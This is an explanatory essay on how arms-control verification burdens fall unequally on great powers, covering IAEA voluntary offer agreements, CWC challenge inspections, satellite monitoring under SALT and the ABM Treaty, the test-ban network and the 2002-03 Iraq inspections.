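# Unequal verification burdens on great powers in arms control, and whether AI verification could bind them equally

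## What a verification burden is and how it can be unequal

Japan and the United States both belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and both have large civilian nuclear industries. Japan must put all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under international inspection. The United States gives inspectors a list of facilities to choose from, which excludes anything of direct national security significance, and it may later remove a facility from the list or withdraw material. The American terms are in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a page from the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation that gives the agreement's text and history.

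A state's verification burden is what it must declare, open to inspection, pay for and put up with so that others can check its compliance. In arms control, the most powerful states have often carried a lighter burden than other states, and sometimes a heavier one. This inequality has become an issue again with proposals for rules on advanced AI, because the leading developers are in the United States and China.

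### The treaties and their inspectors

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five of the treaty's 191 parties qualify: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The others are non-weapon states and have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires only the non-weapon states to accept inspection.

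The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects states through safeguards, its system of accounting, measurement, seals, cameras and visits. A non-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its peaceful nuclear material. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states has signed a voluntary offer agreement. Under these agreements, the agency selects from the facilities that the state has offered, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*.

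The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has no such division. It bans chemical weapons for every party, and any party that owned a stockpile had to destroy it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections.

### From declaration to finding

A state has to report first so that inspectors have something to check. Under the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, a state sends an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. After that it reports changes in its stock, supplies design information for each facility and keeps its records for at least five years.

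Underneath, this is bookkeeping. The operator of a plant takes the opening stock, adds what came in and subtracts what went out. Then the staff measure what is really there. Leaving aside small corrections, the sum is:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should hold 520 kg. If the count comes to 518 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for, and the inspectors have to judge whether measurement error explains the gap. The IAEA therefore states the unaccounted-for amount together with the limits of accuracy of the measurements.

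In a routine inspection, IAEA staff check the state's reports against the plant's records and take their own measurements. Seals and cameras monitor the plant between visits. The agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Routine visits can miss secret work because they go to places the state has declared. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, Iraq, a non-weapon state, evaded safeguards for years by working at undeclared sites. The IAEA later drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access and that states may accept or decline.

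A challenge inspection investigates suspicions about a particular place, whether or not it has been declared. The CWC has the most developed procedure, set out in two parts of the treaty text, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, both on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Any party may request an inspection anywhere in any other party's territory. The head of the OPCW passes the request to the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country, and that state has no veto. Only the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, can stop the inspection. It has 12 hours to do so and needs the votes of three-quarters of all its members, and neither the requesting state nor the suspected state takes part in the decision.

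Entering the site takes longer. The host has up to 36 hours after the team's arrival to bring it to the site's boundary. If the two sides disagree about where that boundary is, they have another 72 hours to settle it. Inspectors may therefore wait 108 hours, or four and a half days, before they go in. Within the first 12 hours, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave, because the suspect site could otherwise go unmonitored for days.

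Inside the site, inspectors work under managed access, a set of limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and clear papers from offices. It may restrict sample analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals, or let inspectors choose a set number of buildings to enter instead of seeing them all. It may also take measures necessary to protect national security, but it may not use that right to hide a violation. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion by other means, such as lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

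In the last step, an international body, rather than the accuser, makes a finding. In a chemical case, the Executive Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. In nuclear safeguards, the decision lies with the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is also made up of member states. Under the model agreement, the Board can act if the IAEA is unable to verify that no material was diverted to weapons, even if no one has established that a diversion took place. Its remedies include a report to the UN Security Council.

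Iran is an example of such a failure. In June 2026 the European Union told the Board that the agency had been unable to draw any conclusion for 2025 about material at several Iranian facilities (European External Action Service, *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026). Findings can also affect a state's standing inside the organisation. Syria had lost its vote at the OPCW and regained it in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026).

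### Five questions for comparing regimes

Inequality can enter at any of these steps. Five questions catch most of it.

1. Who must accept inspection? Under the NPT the duty falls on non-weapon states, under the CWC on every party.

2. What does inspection cover? It may reach all material of a kind, or only certain facilities. Even "all" has an edge. A non-weapon state may take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as a submarine reactor. It must first make an arrangement with the IAEA, and it must keep the agency informed of how much material is outside safeguards and what it consists of.

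3. Who may refuse, and what? Refusal comes in many sizes. A state under a comprehensive safeguards agreement may object to a particular inspector, in which case the IAEA proposes another, and repeated objections go to the Board. A state facing a challenge inspection may turn away the accuser's observer, and the final report then records the refusal. Withdrawing a whole facility is a refusal of another order.

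4. Who carries the effort and cost? Under the model agreement a member state and the IAEA each pay their own expenses, and the agency pays for any extra measurements its inspectors request. That division leaves the host with the record-keeping, the escorts and whatever production it loses while inspectors are in the plant. A state outside the IAEA has to repay the agency's expenses as well.

5. Who can check others by its own means? A state with reconnaissance satellites and signals intelligence can watch its rivals without asking anyone, while a state without them depends far more on inspectors and on what its allies choose to share. Commercial satellites have narrowed this gap somewhat. The IAEA itself bought more than 2,800 such images in 2025.

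### Equality in the text and equality in practice

The NPT's terms are unequal. A treaty with equal terms can also burden its parties very unequally once inspections begin, as the following hypothetical case shows.

Three countries ban a poison and agree that every plant making a certain ingredient will receive one three-day inspection a year. Country A has 60 such plants, country B has three and country C has none. Inspectors therefore spend 180 days a year in A, nine in B and none in C. Country A hosts about 95 per cent of the inspections, even though the same rule applies to all three countries.

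Country A complains, and the three countries amend the rule so that none has to host more than five visits a year. Now A hosts five and B hosts three. This looks much fairer by the number of visits but worse by the chance of catching a cheat. Inspectors are still certain to visit each of B's plants within the year, but if they pick A's plants at random, the chance that they visit one where a violation is taking place is 5 in 60, or about 8 per cent. The cap applies to every country but reduces visits only for the largest. Negotiators who want one kind of equality, whether in visits per country, visits per plant or the odds of detection, may have to give up another.

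Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) had the same duty to destroy its stockpile, but the burden fell on a few. The 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that parties have declared and destroyed since 1997 came from just eight of them, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention.

Nuclear safeguards fall unevenly even among non-weapon states. By May 2023 the IAEA had comprehensive safeguards agreements with 182 states, about 100 of which also had a small quantities protocol. Liou explains in *Legally bound*, an IAEA article, that this protocol reduces the burden on countries with little or no nuclear activity. The Additional Protocol adds to the burden, and the IAEA counted 137 states that had it in force alongside a comprehensive agreement in 2024. Two non-weapon states with identical duties under the NPT can therefore face quite different inspections, partly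 because of their nuclear holdings and partly because of the agreements they have accepted.

### Two views of inspecting the powerful

One school of thought holds that inspecting a state that is already allowed nuclear weapons adds little. Safeguards exist to detect the diversion of civilian material to bombs. The IAEA could account for every gram in an American power reactor, and the United States could still lawfully build warheads from material it keeps elsewhere. Other countries would learn almost nothing about the American arsenal from a clean result, and the United States would break no promise by withdrawing material from safeguards.

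Inspectors are also scarce. Nearly 50 governments helped work out the NPT safeguards system in 1970 and 1971, and they recognised that the United States and the United Kingdom had as many eligible facilities as all the non-weapon states combined. Inspecting the American and British facilities too would have doubled the safeguards budget, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. On this view, inspectors' time is better spent where a finding would change something. This reasoning depends on the NPT allowing some states to keep nuclear weapons, so it does not carry over to the CWC, under which no state may keep chemical weapons.

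The rival view is that rules that exempt the strongest states lose the consent of everyone else and leave the main danger unchecked. The five nuclear-weapon states own most of the world's nuclear warheads, and safeguards do not cover those warheads. Article VI of the NPT obliges every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but no inspector checks their progress. Consent was already a problem in 1967, when Japan and the non-weapon states of the European Community opposed a one-sided inspection duty because they feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their trade secrets while American competitors went undisturbed.

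By 2026 the complaint was mostly about disarmament. The NPT's review conference ended that May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that the five nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume that others would keep their promises regardless of whether the five kept theirs (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). The five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

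All this is good evidence of resentment, but it is harder to say whether it is evidence of lost consent. The conference broke down largely over a sentence about Iran that the United States insisted on and Iran refused. Inequality was part of that dispute too, because Iran also objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities. And states are still signing up for inspection. Guinea and Somalia both brought a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol into force in 2026.

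## 1946 to 1985: how nuclear-weapon states came to volunteer for inspection

The first plan for nuclear inspection made no exception for great powers. Bernard Baruch presented it for the United States on 14 June 1946 at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would control all atomic activities dangerous to world security, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Besides inspecting plants, the authority would own or manage the dangerous ones itself, according to the IAEA's *Years in Review*.

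Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a proposal to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow. Baruch wanted a working system of control before the United States gave up its bombs, while Gromyko wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Only the United States had any in 1946, so the order of these steps decided which side would have to trust the other first.

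On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan. The proposed authority would have stood outside the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and would have decided by majority vote. The United States clearly had the majority, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021). Opening every country's plants to inspection on the same terms would not have answered this complaint, which was about who gave the inspectors their orders.

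Better voting rules might not have saved the plan either. According to *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a University of Maryland collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The commission argued for three years without result, and the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, effectively ended its work.

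### Reactors opened before the treaty

The IAEA, founded in 1957, had a much smaller role than the authority Baruch had proposed. It could inspect only where a state had agreed, and its early safeguards applied to particular items, such as a reactor that one country had sold to another on condition of peaceful use. A state could also submit a facility to safeguards unilaterally. The *Agency's Safeguards System* of 1965, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), provides for all these cases.

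The United States was an early volunteer. It first announced that it would ask the IAEA to inspect four reactors for an agreed period: two at Brookhaven National Laboratory, one at Argonne National Laboratory and one under construction at Piqua, Ohio. By 11 June 1964, when the agency's Board accepted an American invitation, the Yankee Nuclear Power Station had replaced the Argonne reactor on the list. The IAEA had not helped to build any of the four, and the United States said it was volunteering them to support the agency's expanding safeguards programme.

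Yankee, in Massachusetts, was a working power station that could produce more than 100 kg of plutonium a year. Britain followed in 1966 by offering its Bradwell station, which made about a kilogram of plutonium a day at full load, according to the IAEA's *More Important Safeguards Developments*. Under the 1965 rules, inspectors could have access at all times to a reactor able to produce more than 60 kg a year, a threshold both stations far exceeded. The offers were therefore substantial, but they left the rest of the American and British nuclear industries uninspected.

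### The industrial states' objection

The draft NPT turned unequal inspection into a grievance, because Article III required only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The US State Department's declassified history of the negotiations lists German, Italian and Japanese objections among the first allied reactions to a compromise draft of September 1967.

Several industrial states feared for their trade secrets and argued that safeguards would add to their companies' costs, according to *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, a 1988 article by von Baeckmann, who advised the head of the IAEA's safeguards department. The companies worried about their contracts with customers and suppliers as well as their technology. A West German firm bidding against an American one for a reactor order would have to pay for extra record-keeping and open its plant to foreign inspectors, some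 of whom might be American, while its rival did neither. In later discussions, states raised the principle of reciprocity, under which a country whose nationals served as IAEA inspectors abroad ought to receive inspectors at home.

Negotiators tried and failed to write some inspection of nuclear-weapon states into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By late 1967, according to the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the issue had become a serious obstacle to getting the big industrial countries to accept the treaty.

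On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson made an offer outside the treaty. Once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Johnson said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. Two days later, a British minister told the House of Commons that the United Kingdom would make the same offer, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only".

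Johnson's exception, read strictly, contradicts his first sentence, since no non-weapon state could keep inspectors out of a peaceful plant by calling it a matter of national security. But the exception did little harm to the bargain, because the objectors wanted inspections of their commercial rivals, and warhead factories did not compete with them for business. West Germany and Japan both publicly stressed the importance of the two offers.

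The same countries then helped to reduce the inspections they had won. In the 1970 and 1971 talks on the safeguards system, Australia proposed to avoid doubling the budget by limiting full inspections to American and British facilities that had an advanced design or were sensitive in international competition, with less than full inspections at the others. Italy, Japan and West Germany supported this. One suggestion at the time was to use between a fifth and a third of the effort that full safeguards would need. Von Baeckmann reports that the IAEA never reached even that level.

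Australia and several others also wanted every eligible American plant to carry at least part of the burden by supplying design information, keeping accounts and sending reports. This time the IAEA objected, because it feared the paperwork would overwhelm its staff. The solution was a protocol to the American agreement that lets the agency pick a second group of plants, which must keep records and file reports but receive no routine inspections.

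### The model and the voluntary offers, clause by clause

The voluntary offers take much of their wording from INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, and differ from it in a handful of clauses. The American agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists has posted online, is a good one to compare with the model.

Inspections have a different objective in the United States than in non-weapon states. In a non-weapon state, inspectors verify that nobody has diverted material to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. The model agreement also counts diversion "for purposes unknown", so the agency can raise concerns without finding a bomb programme. In the United States, inspectors verify that material has left safeguarded facilities only as the agreement allows, and the agreement does not limit what the United States may use the material for. A clean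 result in Japan is therefore evidence that Japan has not turned its declared civil material into bombs, but in the United States it shows only that the government followed the procedure for taking material out.

On paper, coverage differs less than one might expect. Apart from the national security exclusion, the main difference is that a non-weapon state's safeguards also cover peaceful activities under its control abroad, while American safeguards apply only within the United States.

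The list of facilities makes a larger difference. The model has no list of eligible facilities because safeguards apply to the material wherever it is in the peaceful programme, but a voluntary offer cannot work without one. The American government alone decides which facilities are on the list. When the IAEA selects from the list, it has to help the United States avoid treating similar American companies unequally. Inside a selected plant, the agency must follow the same procedures as in a similar plant in a non-weapon state.

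A non-weapon state has only a few ways to end safeguards on material. The IAEA may determine that the material has been used up, diluted beyond any relevant nuclear use or lost beyond practical recovery. Another country may take responsibility for it after an export, or the state may agree terms with the agency for a non-nuclear use, such as making alloys. A state that withdraws material for a submarine reactor must still make clear that none of it will go into explosives. The United States only has to give advance notice, and safeguards end when the material leaves. To remove a whole selected facility from the list, it must notify the agency beforehand and state how much material is inside. In "exceptional circumstances" it may skip the advance notice.

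The IAEA's obligations also differ. Under the model agreement, the agency has "the right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all the material, but under the American agreement it has only the right, which it can leave unused if its budget is short.

The enforcement procedure is also more lenient toward the United States. The Board can act against a non-weapon state because of a failure to verify alone, provided the state has had a reasonable chance to offer reassurance. Before acting against the United States, the Board must determine that there has been non-compliance. It may then call for a remedy, and it can take the matter further only if the United States fails to correct the problem in reasonable time.

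A non-weapon state's agreement lasts as long as the state belongs to the NPT. But either side can end the American agreement on six months' notice if the two cannot agree on changes needed to keep it serving its original purpose.

### Five offers of different width

In 1976, Britain signed an agreement to carry out its pledge, before the United States did. By then, several non-weapon states with large nuclear industries had concluded their own agreements. France, the Soviet Union and China made no pledge in 1967, and their later offers were much narrower.

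| State | Agreement and entry into force | What the state offers | Grounds needed to withdraw material | IAEA's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | INFCIRC/263, 1978 (replaced by INFCIRC/951 at the end of 2020) | All material, subject to national security exclusions | National security | Right and obligation at the facilities it selects |
| United States | INFCIRC/288, 1980 | All facilities without direct national security significance | None stated | Right |
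| France | INFCIRC/290, 1981 | Material that France designates | None stated | Right and obligation at the facilities it selects |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | INFCIRC/327, 1985 | Several power stations and research reactors | None stated | Right |
| China | INFCIRC/369, 1989 | Certain civil facilities | None stated | Right |

The British and American offers cover everything civil except what the government removes, while the other three cover only what the government chooses to include. The British agreement of 1978 applies safeguards to "all source or special fissionable material" outside the security exclusions, as quoted in the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017). Its replacement, the IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021), keeps that coverage and allows Britain to delete a facility from its list only for reasons of national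 security. That makes the British terms the strictest of the five, although Britain itself judges what its security requires.

France, by contrast, told its European partners that the agreement must have no effect, direct or indirect, on any material that it had not explicitly decided to submit, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)519* (1977). The agreement met this demand by letting France designate the material and remove installations, or parts of them, from the list at any time, according to IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978 entre la France* (1981). France was not yet a party to the NPT, so it had no treaty commitment to cite. Its stated aim was to encourage more states to accept safeguards.

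The Soviet Union described its offer as "an act of good will" in the preamble to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985). In 1946, Gromyko had refused to put Soviet plants under an authority that could outvote Moscow. The 1985 agreement carried no such danger because Moscow wrote the list of facilities and could withdraw material by notifying the agency. Moscow could also end the agreement on six months' notice if, after consultation, it considered that the agreement no longer served its purpose.

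In September 1985, a month after the first inspection in the Soviet Union, China surprised the IAEA's member states by offering to open some of its civil plants to inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. By then, all five nuclear-weapon states had at least offered to let inspectors in. China signed its agreement three years later. The preamble to the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989) does not mention the NPT, which China joined only in March 1992, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. The American and Soviet agreements provide for the same inspection procedures as in similar plants in non-weapon states, while the corresponding Chinese article refers only to the procedures set out in the agreement itself.

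The five offers cannot be ranked on a single scale. The French offer covers far less than the American one, but once the IAEA selects a French installation, it has a duty to see that safeguards apply there. It has no such duty at any installation in the United States. The French duty is weaker than it sounds, because the agency can avoid it by not selecting the installation.

### One batch of uranium in two countries

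To see the effect of these clauses, suppose a mining company in the early 1980s sells 100 tonnes of natural uranium to West Germany and another 100 tonnes to the United States, both for power stations.

Neither lot is under safeguards at the mine, because both agreements exclude mining and ore processing. When its lot arrives, West Germany must report the quantity and composition to the IAEA. The United States also reports its imports, under a separate commitment.

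Full safeguards begin in West Germany once the uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, and it stays in the accounts from then on. Enrichment turns the 100 tonnes into roughly 12 tonnes of reactor fuel and a large remainder of depleted uranium. Both stay under safeguards, as does the plutonium that forms in the fuel while the reactor runs. West Germany may ask the agency to exempt natural uranium, up to 10 tonnes in the whole country at any time. It may burn the fuel, store it or export it, but sending any of the material to a weapons workshop would break the NPT.

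The American lot goes through the same physical steps, but inspectors see it only if it passes through a plant that the IAEA has selected. At a selected plant, they check the accounts and take measurements just as they would in West Germany. If the government then decides that it wants 50 of the 100 tonnes for its weapons programme, it can notify the IAEA and move the uranium without breaking any rule. The accounts then list the 50 tonnes as removed, not missing. If the agency had never selected the plant, the government would not have needed to give that notice.

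The seller can change this by supplying the uranium on condition that the buyer use it only for peaceful purposes, a promise that would bind the United States. John Moore, a British energy minister, told the House of Commons that Britain could not withdraw material that a supplier country had restricted to civil use (UK Parliament, 1983). The voluntary offers also protect older promises of this kind. They suspend IAEA inspections under earlier agreements only if the state keeps at least an equivalent amount and quality of material under inspection.

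A country selling uranium could impose an obligation on a great power that the NPT did not, so some of the inspection in nuclear-weapon states was less voluntary than the name suggests. Von Baeckmann found that a major share of the IAEA's work in those states in 1986 went to facilities it had selected because of such obligations.

### What the offers achieved

Von Baeckmann was certain that inspections in nuclear-weapon states had helped persuade other countries to accept safeguards. But he also wrote that these inspections did not contribute directly to non-proliferation. They gave assurance about only a small fraction of the nuclear material in those states, and a government could withdraw even that from inspection just by giving notice.

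The first judgement looks right for the industrial countries, although the timing complicates it. Johnson made his pledge in 1967, but the American agreement took effect only in 1980. West Germany and Japan had accepted the NPT by then, so the promise of inspections persuaded them, and the inspections themselves came later. Von Baeckmann relies partly on the preambles in which the nuclear-weapon states explained their own motives, which are weak evidence of other countries' motives. West Germany's declaration on signing the NPT, which he also cites, is better evidence.

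He also admits that the spread of safeguards to the remaining non-weapon states had stagnated over the previous ten years. The first four offers came into force during that period. Perhaps the offers had already won over the countries that cared about commercial fairness. India, for example, stayed outside the NPT because it objected to dividing the world into states with and without nuclear weapons, and inspecting an American power station did not address that objection.

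British ministers shared his second judgement. Moore told Parliament that the British agreement, unlike those of non-weapon states, "was not intended to provide an assurance" that civil material would stay out of defence use. He added that Britain had never withdrawn plutonium from its electricity boards' power stations. But he was describing British policy, which a later government could have changed without breaking the agreement.

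"No direct contribution" is a little harsh, because one purpose that von Baeckmann himself lists is to corroborate transfers between nuclear-weapon states and non-weapon states. If Japan reports shipping spent fuel to Britain, the IAEA can check Japan's figure against Britain's, which makes it harder for a non-weapon state to hide material by recording it as exported. Inspectors also trained in these plants. At a British enrichment plant, they helped develop a yes-or-no test for whether the gas in a pipe is free of highly enriched uranium.

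Non-weapon states wanted more of these inspections. The 1985 NPT review conference welcomed the four agreements that then existed and asked for a study of whether safeguards could extend to more civil facilities in nuclear-weapon states. Von Baeckmann expected such inspections to matter much more once the great powers began to cut their arsenals, because safeguards on all civil material could then keep it from returning to weapons. That would require nuclear-weapon states to give up their right to withdraw material from safeguards, which all five agreements preserve.

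## From 1972: satellites and other national means of checking treaties

The voluntary offers let inspectors into power stations, but nobody inspected the missiles and submarines that carried nuclear weapons. When the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit them in May 1972, each side relied on what it could observe without entering the other's territory. Arms controllers call a state's own satellites, radars, seismometers and listening posts its national technical means.

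That month the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles, and the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for such missiles for five years. Neither provided for inspectors. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), treaties of this early type depended on satellites and presumably on spies, while later ones added declarations and on-site inspections.

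### What satellites and sensors can see

Satellites work well for counting things that are large, outdoors and slow to build. A missile silo, a deep concrete shaft, takes many months to dig, and a missile submarine eventually has to leave its construction hall. That is why SALT I counted launchers instead of missiles. Satellites could not show how many spare missiles the other side kept in warehouses, or how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. Radar could track a test flight and detect how many warheads the missile released, but this showed only what that type of missile could carry.

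Seismometers can pick up an underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. The smallest explosion they can identify depends on the rock, the distance and whether the tester has tried to muffle it.

### The right to look

The Soviet Union at first denied that anyone had a right to photograph it. In 1955, Nikita Khrushchev called President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan for mutual aerial photography a "bald espionage plot", as Dorn recounts in *Peacekeeping Satellites* (1987). When American reconnaissance satellites followed, Soviet diplomats campaigned at the United Nations to have them declared illegal. The United States replied that no country owned space, and quietly briefed its closest allies on how useful the satellites were. In September 1963 the Soviet delegate gave a speech without the usual objections. The Soviet Union seems to have had its own reconnaissance satellites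 by then, since Khrushchev had offered that July to show satellite photographs to the Belgian foreign minister.

The 1972 agreements made this truce law. Article XII of the ABM Treaty, posted by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, lets each side use its national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law", which covers a satellite in orbit but not a spy plane in Soviet airspace. Each side also promises not to interfere with the other's means, for instance by blinding or shooting down a satellite, and not to impede verification through deliberate concealment. The Interim Agreement repeats these clauses almost word for word.

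The concealment ban does not require changes in "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", in the Interim Agreement's wording as reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. This exception left room for disputes. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that American crews put over Minuteman missile silos during building work, and the United States later modified them. American critics complained too. While the next treaty, SALT II, was still under negotiation, the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* pointed to signs that the Soviet Union was developing ways to hinder American monitoring.

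This verification burden was very light for the two superpowers. They opened no buildings, hosted no inspectors, and tolerated photography that they could hardly have prevented. The large expense was the satellites, which the state doing the checking paid for.

Other countries got nothing from these clauses. If American analysts saw a suspicious silo, the United States could raise it privately in the two sides' commission for disputes, announce it publicly, or keep quiet to protect the source. Sweden or India could not check either an accusation or a reassurance. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, count ten non-interference clauses in 33 arms control treaties and say all ten are in bilateral treaties, though the multilateral 1996 nuclear test ban also contains one.

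### France's plan to share the satellites

On 25 May 1978, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France told the UN General Assembly that disarmament had to take place "under the control of all" (quoted in Dupuy, *The Structures and the Role of an International Agency*). He proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, which would put observation satellites at the service of every country. The agency would start as a centre for interpreting images supplied by states that had satellites, then add its own ground receiving stations, and finally its own satellites.

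The General Assembly voted 121 to 0 that autumn to study the idea, with 18 abstentions from the Soviet bloc and the United States. Of the 38 governments that then sent in views, only the United States and Cuba disapproved.

The United States replied that the agency was "neither feasible nor desirable". It argued that member states would struggle to agree on how to make decisions and who could see the data, that interpreting an image often requires information from many other sources, and that the cost would be prohibitive. It also argued that the parties to an agreement could verify it most effectively themselves.

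The point about interpretation is serious, because an analyst who sees a new building in a photograph may need an intercepted phone call to know what it is for, and no intelligence service would hand such intercepts to an agency with 150 member states. But the last argument helps only parties that have satellites. Another government, apparently Austria although Dorn prints "Australia", answered that almost no states could observe the nuclear forces that endangered them, while only the states owning those forces could verify each other. It called this a main reason for other countries' distrust.

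Several of the plan's supporters, including Canada, Japan and Egypt, thought the agency would need the superpowers' cooperation, which it never got. In 1982 France asked the Assembly for a report on practical arrangements and won again, with 126 votes. This time the Soviet Union and its allies voted against, arguing that the agency would monitor states without any link to disarmament, and the United States abstained. Support was also weakening elsewhere. The Netherlands had called the French initiative praiseworthy, but doubted that all countries would accept "intrusive and indiscriminate" collection of information about them. When Dorn was writing in 1987, the Assembly had not formally considered the plan since 1983.

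A UN expert group had found no legal obstacle to the agency, so the obstacle was political. A smaller version opened in Spain in the early 1990s, when the Western European Union, a defence alliance, set up a centre to analyse satellite images for its members. The European Union later took it over. The centre pools this capability among allies, but the states that most wanted the French plan had no allies with satellites, so it does not help them.

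### The test ban's shared sensors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 came much closer to France's aim. It bans all nuclear explosions, and its International Monitoring System is designed to detect them with seismometers on land, hydrophones in the sea, sensors for very low-pitched sound in the air, and samplers for radioactive particles and gases. By February 2026, 307 of the planned 337 facilities were certified and operating, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that runs the network. Every member state is entitled to the data. The United States and Russia host more of the facilities than any other countries, though hosting a seismometer is a light burden compared with an inspection.

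The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty leaves its member states, rather than the CTBTO, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. This gives an advantage to governments with many seismologists and with other evidence to compare.

Under Article IV of the treaty, a state that wants inspectors to visit the site of an event may base its request on data from the shared network, technical information from its own national means, or both. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members must vote for the inspection for it to go ahead. Twenty-two members can therefore block a request by voting no, abstaining or staying away. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's own council votes to stop it.

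China and several developing countries fought the use of national data during the negotiations. Few states could collect such data, so few could bring a case about an explosion too small for the shared network to identify. Those few could also choose which images to show. Iran wanted national means only to supplement the network and to be phased out as it improved. When it signed the treaty, China declared that it opposed any abuse of verification rights, including the use of espionage or human intelligence, to infringe its sovereignty.

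The United States and its allies would not give up information that might expose a small test. They won on the principle, but the objectors got limits on its use. States must obtain the data lawfully, and it must be technical, so a spy's report cannot be grounds for an inspection. China also got the threshold for approving an inspection raised from a simple majority of the council to 30 votes. This seems a reasonable bargain on paper, because a state with satellites may accuse another but has to show enough of its evidence to convince 29 other council members.

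Nobody has been able to try it out, because the treaty takes effect only after all 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine of them, including China and the United States, have not.

### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

Iraq is the best-documented case in which inspectors on the ground could test a great power's private evidence. UN and IAEA inspectors returned in November 2002, after four years' absence, to look for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented satellite photographs and intercepted conversations to the UN Security Council as proof that Iraq was hiding such programmes.

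One set of photographs showed trucks at a munitions depot. American analysts had identified the trucks as decontamination vehicles for chemical weapons, and Powell said that Iraq had cleaned up the site before inspectors came. Nine days later Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, replied that Iraq had declared the site and would have expected his teams to visit it. He added that the two images had been taken several weeks apart and that the movement at the site could just as easily have been routine.

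The nuclear claims fared worse. The United States said that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, told the Council on 7 March that his inspectors had examined the purchases and found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. Another claim was that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. American officials had obtained documents about the supposed deal in October 2002 but did not give them to the IAEA until February 2003. The agency soon established that the documents were forged.

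The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March. The American-led survey group that searched the country afterwards concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq had no militarily significant stocks of chemical weapons.

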